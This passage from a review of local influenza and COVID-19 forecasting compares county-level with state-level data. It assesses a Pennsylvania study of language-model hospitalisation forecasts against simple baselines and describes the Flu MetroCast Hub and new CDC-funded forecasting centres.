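|---|---|---|---|
| US hub's COVID-19 case forecasts | Each model with the baseline | Reported cases | All counties, four-fifths with fewer than about 93,000 people |
| Kim and colleagues | Local data with state data | Influenza's share of emergency visits | HSAs with more than 250,000 people |
| White and León | Larger populations with smaller ones | Hospital admissions and shares of emergency visits | Mainly states, and California's counties for admissions |

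At least four-fifths of the counties in the COVID-19 evaluation were too small to qualify for the influenza study on their own. Case counts are also more vulnerable to changes in testing than a share of visits, and forecasters had no past COVID-19 seasons to learn from. None of these studies compared local with state data in small counties, where choosing between them is hardest.

### Language models and simple forecasts in Pennsylvania

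*Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs* (Makkuni and Joshi, 2026) tests one-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalisations in 60 of Pennsylvania's 67 counties, including small ones. Makkuni and Joshi gave a large language model each county's name and last eight weekly figures, and asked it for the next week's. They compared its answers with simple statistical forecasts from the same eight weeks.

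They also tried adding three inputs to an autoregression: intensive-care beds, ventilator use, and internet searches about loss of smell or taste. In a hybrid version, the language model first predicted next week's values of these inputs, and the autoregression used the predictions. These are the average percentage errors, with the counties divided into three groups by their average number of hospitalisations:

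| Method | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 23.8% | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| Exponential smoothing with a trend | 26.5% | 22.5% | 15.5% |
| Autoregression | 32.4% | 26.9% | 20.1% |
| Language model alone | 25.4% | 22.6% | 19.6% |
| Autoregression with three extra inputs | 35.7% | 31.2% | 26.1% |
| Hybrid | 31.2% | 24.9% | 18.8% |

Every method had its largest errors in the counties with the fewest patients. Among the simple methods, repeating the last value did best in those counties, where an apparent trend is often chance, and smoothing with a trend did best in the counties with the most patients. This fits the trade-off between relevance and noise, although the differences are small compared with the variation between counties.

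The language model beat the plain autoregression in all three groups, but the autoregression was a weak baseline, since it also did worse than repeating the last value in all three. Eight weeks of data give an autoregression only seven pairs of consecutive values to fit. Adding three inputs means estimating five coefficients from those seven pairs, which probably explains why the additional data made its forecasts worse.

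Makkuni and Joshi conclude that language models are most useful inside a hybrid. Their hybrid was more accurate than both autoregressions in every group, but less accurate than the language model alone in the low and middle groups. In the low, middle and high groups, it was no more accurate than repeating the last value. Their accuracy results therefore give a small county no reason to use the hybrid.

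The target also favoured repeating the last value, because each weekly figure was a 14-day average and half the days in next week's figure were already in this week's. Testing forecasts two or three weeks ahead would have separated the methods better. Most of the forecasts followed changes in demand about a week late, and none of the methods consistently anticipated them. The researchers also did not produce prediction intervals, which matter most where chance plays a large part.

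### The Flu MetroCast Hub

The Flu MetroCast Hub tests local influenza forecasts in real time, which would remove the main weaknesses of the retrospective studies. Its 2025–26 season was due to run from 19 November to 20 May. According to epiENGAGE, teams submitted forecasts for areas in 12 states and New York City, and for the states themselves, so that the organisers could compare the two. The target for each area was the share of visits for influenza, except in New York City, where it was the share for influenza-like illness.

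The organisers planned to compare models by place and scale, and to find out where local forecasts improve most on state forecasts and whether population density, geographic size or the number of population centres explains the difference. Their evaluation could show whether the large one-week gain holds when data arrive late and are revised. The evaluation does not appear to have been published by early December 2026, so the hub does not yet provide evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

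North Carolina's part of the hub combines rural areas, which is a practical way to forecast them. Its northeastern region joins 25 counties, many of them rural, while its southeastern region has seven. HSAs are a reasonable compromise between relevance and noise, because most patients in an area's forecast go to hospitals in that area.

Local officials can also use less demanding products. MADMC lists RespiLens, a dashboard that covers influenza, COVID-19 and RSV and shows forecasts up to three weeks ahead for states and some metropolitan areas. CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024), which the agency was still updating in September 2026, gives the probability that infections are currently growing, by HSA where data allow. This doesn't require predicting future behaviour, but it gives only the direction of change, not the number of patients, so CDC advises using it alongside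 other measures.

### New forecasting centres

In May 2026, CDC offered $16.6 million for a network of research groups on influenza forecasting and expected to make seven awards (*Influenza Modeling and Forecasting*, 2026). One aim was to improve communication with state and local partners. *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC* (Yarbrough, 2026) reports that the University of Texas at Austin will host one of six new centres under a five-year agreement.

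Lauren Ancel Meyers and Spencer Fox, who both worked on the 173-area influenza study, lead the centre, called COMPASS. They plan to model several virus strains, changing immunity and the geography of transmission in more detail, and to add new kinds of data. They will also look for ways to combine mechanistic models with artificial intelligence.

The added detail is more likely to help small areas if the researchers estimate most of it from national or regional data and use each county's own figures mainly to set the current level. Yarbrough does not say how small an area the centre intends to forecast.
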